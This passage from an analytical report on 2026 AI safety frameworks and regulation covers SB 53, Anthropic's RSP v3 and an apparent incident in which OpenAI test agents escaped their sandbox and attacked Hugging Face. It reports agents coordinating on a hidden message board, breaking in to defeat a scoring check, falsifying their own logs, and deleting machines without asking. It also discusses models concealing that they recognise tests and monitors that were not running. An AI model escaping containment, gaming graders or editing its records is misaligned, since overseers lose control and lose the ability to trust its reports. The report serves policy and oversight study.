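The audit and the deployment ban, the two provisions most likely to reveal a poor test, disappeared. The act still lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services write rules, including further reporting requirements, a power that California lacks. The office could, for instance, require companies to state in advance which results would change their conclusions, as Reed and colleagues recommended in 2025.

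Neither state requires an audit of a company's framework. However, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies.

In the European Union, the safety and security chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI spells out what the AI Act requires of developers, and the code expects companies to provide safety and security reports. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, write that companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Regulators therefore started from a document that AI companies had designed for themselves, whereas drug and device companies built their standard package of validation documents around what they thought regulators wanted.

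### Anthropic's second framework

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to cover SB 53 and other regulations. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary policy reflecting its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. Anthropic therefore has two policies on much the same risks, and SB 53 requires it to follow only the Frontier Compliance Framework.

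This may be ordinary legal drafting. The law lists subjects a framework must address, and a document organised around that list is easier for officials to check. Keeping the voluntary policy separate also lets Anthropic set goals it might miss. If every goal carried a possible $1 million penalty, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious ones.

A less favourable reading is that Anthropic has written one document for the regulator and makes its decisions under a separate policy, which it can weaken without legal consequence. The law gives reasons to doubt the strongest version of this reading. Anthropic must implement its compliance framework as well as publish it, and the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk is broad enough to cover claims about the voluntary policy. Anthropic also did not need a second document to escape its old promises, because SB 53 lets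 a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

The first reading better explains why Anthropic wrote two documents, but the second could still come to describe how it uses them. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, all of which are in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. It gave no reason, and Williams and Freund suggest that it may no longer think these risks are likely to end in catastrophe. If so, Anthropic may now assess nuclear risk mainly because the law requires it, and those tests are most at risk of becoming a formality. A useful check would be whether a bad result on one of them would delay a release.

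### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "High" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

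The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and the law by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had set out this interpretation in the safety report it released with the model.

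Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This complaint is fair whichever interpretation is right, because when a company explains a rule on the day the rule would first bind it, outsiders can't tell whether the company always interpreted the rule that way or changed its interpretation to suit its needs.

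The dispute was also about evidence. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Much therefore depends on whether the rule requires safeguards when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic had applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, while OpenAI left its extra safeguards off because its tests had not shown one.

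Ambiguity in its framework might help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements than against a charge of failing to comply with the framework. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements. It does not mention the separate duty to comply, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding for or against OpenAI appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law only required a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

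In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the unfair competition claim carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Even when prosecutors believe a company has ignored its safety policies, they may prefer older laws that courts know well.

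### Pressure to find that a model was safe

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, explained his reasons in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He is unusually frank about how a safety policy can distort the assessments it depends on.

Under the old policy, a model that crossed certain thresholds would have needed security that Anthropic could not realistically provide within about two years. That security would probably have had to withstand attacks by governments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed such a threshold, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". There was similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be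 strong enough.

Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Outsiders can't easily check this, and he works for Anthropic. His admission is embarrassing for the company, which makes it more believable, but it also supports the change he had been advocating for a year.

Events shortly before the rewrite fit his account. One of the old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced that threshold and the one above it with a single threshold. It was taken from the higher of the two and covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress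 into one.

Anthropic therefore removed a threshold just as it was having difficulty showing that its model was still below it. Karnofsky would answer that such thresholds were the problem. A critic could reply that this one was working as intended, because it was about to force an uncomfortable decision. In Anthropic's favour, it supplemented its judgement about Opus 4.6 with a published report on the risk that the model could carry out sabotage, as it had promised to do for its more capable models.

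### Following the letter of the rules

Karnofsky also worried that people who think a safeguard is unreasonable will try hard to meet "its letter rather than its spirit". He called this goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target.

Anthropic staff interpreted the wording of the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard differently. Some thought it required that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover theft by such employees. Karnofsky believed Anthropic probably met this weaker requirement even without one of its main new controls, a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 protections,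 Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders. A reader who learned only that Anthropic had met the standard would not have known how much protection this involved.

Missing a deadline can serve the purpose of a safety policy if the extra time improves the tests. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late because its staff wanted to improve elicitation. It responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. More seriously, it also found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or having it reason step by step. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much of the model's ability.

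Karnofsky also describes a document that improved the work. When Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections, he helped write a report explaining to its board and the public why the company believed the protections met the standard. Staff had to gather information from many parts of the company, which showed them their biggest weaknesses and which parts of their argument mattered most.

The report continued to influence decisions. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and customers sometimes ask for exemptions from them. When staff considered an exemption or another change, someone would often point out that they would have to explain it in the report's next update. This is one employee's recollection, but it supports the suggestion by Habli and colleagues that engineers learn from preparing a safety case themselves.

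The old policy may also have improved the safeguards. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving help they should refuse. The policy made this a shared goal for teams with otherwise different priorities. A critic who replied to the post estimated that about ten hours' work would still break any model, but admitted spending only about five hours thinking about the question.

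### What version 3 changed

Karnofsky thought Anthropic was using the old thresholds for three purposes at once: describing what would make AI safe worldwide, assessing the company's own risks and pushing its staff to reduce them. Version 3 has a separate document or section for each purpose.

| Job | Where version 3 puts it | How firmly it binds Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what would keep risk low | Recommendations for the whole industry | Anthropic will "strive to advance" them but does not promise to follow them alone |
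| Assess current risk | Risk Reports, every three to six months | Anthropic must publish them |
| Drive improvement | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of specific goals | Anthropic must publish the Roadmap, but the goals are not hard commitments |

A Risk Report goes further than a system card because it assesses the overall danger and explains why Anthropic decided to go ahead. It covers every model Anthropic has released, plus any internal-only model that Anthropic thinks adds significant risk. The report's writer is supposed to describe the risk, whatever it turns out to be, rather than set out to show that a system meets a standard, as the writer of a safety case does. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases" after the Nimrod crash for a similar reason.

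The reports also estimate marginal risk, the amount that Anthropic's models add to the danger already created by others. Even an accurate estimate can reassure readers too much. In an invented example, one widely available model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each similar model from another company adds 0.05 percentage points. With five models in all, the chance is 2.2%. Each company can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points, although the five models together create the entire 2.2%. Readers therefore also need the total.

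The most disputed change in Version 3 was the removal of the commitment to adequate protection. Many people had read that commitment as a promise to pause if necessary, although the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, so the new version weakens its plans for future models but leaves its current safeguards in place.

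Any safety policy that would force a company to stop after a bad test result makes the result matter, but also gives the company a strong motive to avoid it. Under version 3, staff can report a high risk more freely, partly because the report no longer commits the company to act on it. Karnofsky expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to keep pressure on staff to meet their goals.

He also accepts that nothing in version 3 forces a Risk Report or Roadmap to be good. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and shame the companies with weaker ones into improving. That could work if several companies publish similar reports, but Williams and Freund found that no other leading developer was explaining its decisions in this structured way.

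The Roadmap's early results also show how hard it is to judge progress from a list of goals. In April, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both may be useful, but neither shows that a model became safer. Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

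### When an outsider reviews the reports

As first published, version 3 required an independent review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace large, elite research teams, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where rapid advances might endanger international security. The reviewer would check, among other things, whether the redactions materially changed the report's conclusions.

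Two other checks apply more often. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's procedures continues. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report if the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for committing to so little outside review. A reviewer who sees confidential information can criticise the company unfairly, and the company can't answer without revealing secrets. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. Anthropic had tried outside review on only one of its four threat categories. Karnofsky acknowledged that the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower. The company was already arranging a review of its first Risk Report, though the policy did not require one.

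These difficulties are real, but they do not explain the second condition. A report can be misleading without any redactions, for example if the tests behind it were too easy.

Anthropic revised the policy three times by the end of May. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the new research threshold means doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated more plainly that Anthropic remained free to pause. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating reports between scheduled editions.

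Version 3.2, also in April, made the most important change to outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request a review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic's choice of reviewer needs the trust's approval. A review therefore no longer depends only on Anthropic's judgement about its model and its redactions, although the trust is not required to request one.

### Reactions to version 3

Williams and Freund were mostly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also objected that Anthropic would for now be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

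Williams and Freund still preferred the change to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could also have kept the promise on paper and later used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

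The critic who replied to Karnofsky's post saw the change as a broken promise. The critic said that Anthropic employees had stated more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they had dismissed people who pointed out that Anthropic could revise it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression.

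## July to December 2026: The OpenAI agent break-in and proposals for outside checks

The rules and policies of early 2026 dealt mostly with models that companies release. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

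OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

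Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI determined on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced this the next day.

### What OpenAI's documents had covered

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with SB 53, already listed loss of control as one of four categories of severe risk. The company's definition of severe risk included harm from developing a model as well as from deploying it.

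The framework is less clear about which models get a risk assessment. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight. An outsider could not tell whether this included an unreleased research model being tested.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, two days before the main attack. It covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents involved. OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond users' requests more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely. It also described a simulation of how its staff use the model. In one case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it deleted three others without asking.

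The table compares some of OpenAI's statements with what it and outside investigators later reported.

| What OpenAI had written | What emerged after the break-in |
|---|---|
| Models run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with outside connections restricted by default | OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents exploited unknown flaws in a service available inside it |
| OpenAI continuously monitors its computing environments | Monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations, and a security alert came only on 19 July |
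| OpenAI has procedures for escalating possible safety incidents | One team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not know how significant they were |
| In tests, Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself | Sol agents joined an attack alongside hundreds of agents running the research model |

The sandbox does not fit the definition of displacement, because OpenAI had tested it and the tests could have failed. Those tests missed the flaws that the agents found. The statement about Sol may also have been accurate, since a test of one model working alone does not show what hundreds of cooperating agents can do.

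The gap in monitoring is more troubling. On 26 June, METR (2026) had credited OpenAI with extensive monitoring of the models its staff used and with sharing information about internal incidents. Even if this praise was fair, it could lead readers to think that OpenAI was also monitoring its most dangerous tests. The framework does not list which kinds of work the monitors cover.

The framework's thresholds for loss of control, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory, would not have helped much either. The middle tier describes a model that can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. But the July agents did not need that ability, because no such monitor was running.

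OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this estimate in late August, after studying the attack, so the estimate does not show that the monitors available in early July would have done as well.

### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

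Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution and looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They could already produce answers the program would accept, but they expected it to check whether they had used the permitted method, and they broke in to get around that check. OpenAI had not turned on any such check.

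In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had also falsified the record of what it had done. All the cases they found were small trials, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The FDA prefers system logs to screenshots as evidence, which makes sense only if the tester cannot edit the log, but the system being tested at OpenAI had learned to edit part of its own log.

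More access improved the investigation. On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen to include every agent that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues substantially revised their report after each return visit. Until the third visit, they had thought the name of one of the main organisers referred to a phase of a project.

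Even then, the investigators could not read everything. Most transcripts were extremely long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and sometimes described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed if it had.

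### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In response to the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also began requiring monitors for all training and evaluation in which models as capable as Sol use tools. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI paused some work on another model, Astra, after finding that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. Bad results can therefore stop work at an AI company, at least temporarily and soon after a public embarrassment.

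On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-in triggered no duty under the law. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident under SB 53 only if it causes death or injury.

OpenAI wanted developers to monitor unfinished models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Under this wording, the attack on Hugging Face would clearly count as an incident, but a break-in confined to OpenAI's own systems might not. OpenAI also wanted stronger security throughout a model's development.

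Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, discusses another part of the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane writes that developers should have to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models enter without permission. This rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because the victim could say whether it had received a notice. A duty to monitor is harder to check, since a company could comply by running a monitor that misses most misconduct.

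One objection is that the request would help OpenAI. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he thought the protections might also be necessary. The objection would be stronger if lawmakers extended SB 53's main duties to smaller companies, since those duties currently apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

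### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments properly and misled the public about its safety practices. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

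The allegation most relevant to safety documents is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's report on the complaint. The two figures may reflect different definitions of an incident, and the state still has to prove its case.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes from test environments within days of OpenAI's announcement.

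The lawsuit may also reveal more than those reports did. METR's investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them, but Bonta's office served the company with a subpoena on 30 September.

### When a model recognises a test

An evaluation is useful only if a model behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. The FDA learned that managers write more carefully when they expect an inspector to read their reports. An AI model may likewise behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the results more reassuring without making the model safer.

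Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would misbehave in real use (all numbers here are invented). A test catches 80% of such models and never fails a well-behaved one. If the model passes, the chance that it would misbehave falls to about 5%. Now suppose that badly behaved models recognise the test half the time and behave perfectly whenever they do. The test then catches only 40% of them, and the chance that a model that passes would misbehave is about 13%.

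Testers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in the reasoning it writes before it answers, but these signs are hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety group with early access, found that Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than its predecessor. Sol might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without saying so.

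When METR tested Sol in June, it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment, which makes any good results less reassuring. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

More realistic tests could help. OpenAI estimated how often Sol would give prohibited answers by having it write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. Real conversations probably give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. When OpenAI checked the method on an older model, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. But replacing one reply cannot show what an agent would do over several days with network access.

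### Giving reviewers access to the system

In late July, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents in which AI agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that METR wanted them to establish the facts and then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. METR also wanted them to assess whether the company's planned fixes would work. It thought a full investigation might take weeks or months.

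This proposal addresses the problem of reviewers who read only the file. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues had access to raw transcripts, which let them establish what the agents were trying to do and discover that some records were false. A reviewer with only OpenAI's summary would have had to trust the company on both points.

But their investigation covered only part of what METR had proposed. They did not study how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would work. They did not see OpenAI's own incident report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. The two reports came out on the same day, so a casual reader could have assumed that one confirmed the other.

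An investigation could become a formality if companies invited reviewers only for questions they were happy to have answered. Wijk and colleagues knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. A law that gave investigators access after serious incidents would reduce this pressure, because they would not need an invitation.

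### Audit cards

An audit card is a short statement, published with a test or investigation, that lists who did the work, what access they had and what they could not check. It would help readers tell a thorough test from a weak one. In 2025, none of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues compared fully described how the testers had equipped the model.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed enough about their work to fill in such a card.

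| Question | Entry for the OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Who did the work? | Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, under contract to METR |
| Who paid? | OpenAI paid no fee, but provided free use of its models worth about $400,000 |
| What did they examine? | Agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and interviews with nine researchers |
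| What could they not examine? | The main model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use, and any company data it did not choose to provide |
| Who set the scope? | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request; OpenAI set the dates |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |

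The entry on dates is especially useful because it keeps readers from mistaking the findings for a complete account of the break-in. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, but agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by 19 July.

Cards could turn into paperwork if companies reduced them to boxes to tick. Readers would have learned almost nothing from an entry reading "Independent: yes", though it would have been true of this investigation. Cards also depend on the tester's honesty, and even an accurate card cannot make a weak test stronger. They would work best if readers gave less weight to tests with poor access, because companies would then have a reason to give testers more access.

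### Regular independent audits

Regular audits could reveal a company's failure to keep the commitments in its framework before an accident, rather than in an investigation afterward. By the start of 2026, few outsiders had checked whether companies were keeping these commitments.

OpenAI already has regular audits of a kind. Its framework lists penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, outside security audits, and certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The agents broke out despite these checks. The checks may still have been good, since no audit can find every unknown flaw, but OpenAI does not say in the framework whether they covered the systems where it evaluated its models.

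Anthropic's yearly outside review is closer to an audit of a safety framework, though it covers procedure and not whether the company's conclusions are right.

In September, OpenAI supported two California bills on outside assessment. According to Lehane, one would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set rules on auditors' registration, independence and accountability. OpenAI said it would prefer the federal government to make such assessments compulsory. Setting standards for auditors is a sensible start, but it does not ensure that anyone will hire them or give them access to what they need to see.

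An audit is most likely to become paperwork when the company chooses the evidence. The auditor could instead ask for a list of every evaluation from the past month, pick several at random and request the monitor's output for each. In early July, that request could have revealed that OpenAI was running some of its most dangerous tests without the monitors it used elsewhere. British inspectors used the same method to discover that test scripts were missing for clinical trial software. The auditor could notice a missing record and insist on an explanation without understanding how the models worked.

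### Keeping a safety case up to date

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to maintain a safety case for as long as an aircraft was in service. An AI developer could do the same for a model and its test environment, starting before release. The aim is to catch changes that make an earlier conclusion wrong.

OpenAI's framework already contains part of this idea. When the company accepts a model's remaining risks, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". For the July evaluations, a safety case might have rested on three claims: that agents could not reach the internet, that they could not communicate with each other, and that OpenAI would notice if they did. By late May, an OpenAI team had seen evidence against the first two. Under a well-maintained safety case, that team would have had to report the evidence to whoever approved further tests.

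OpenAI says it instead treated the agents' activity in early July as a security problem. Engineers removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board. The company then resumed its evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

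There is little evidence on how well a maintained safety case works for AI. The best evidence is probably Karnofsky's recollection of how Anthropic's report on its own safeguards influenced later decisions. Nobody has compared companies that maintain such documents with companies that don't.

Maintenance can also become routine. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports for its most capable models, and may leave a report alone if a model's abilities have not materially changed. The first message an agent left for others, on 12 May, came only 60 days before the main attack on Hugging Face, so a scheduled review could easily have missed the whole episode. OpenAI also promises to update its reports on models covered by the EU's AI Act after a serious incident, but someone first has to recognise the incident as serious. The engineers running the tests are the most likely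 to do so, but they can help only if they know which claims the safety case depends on.
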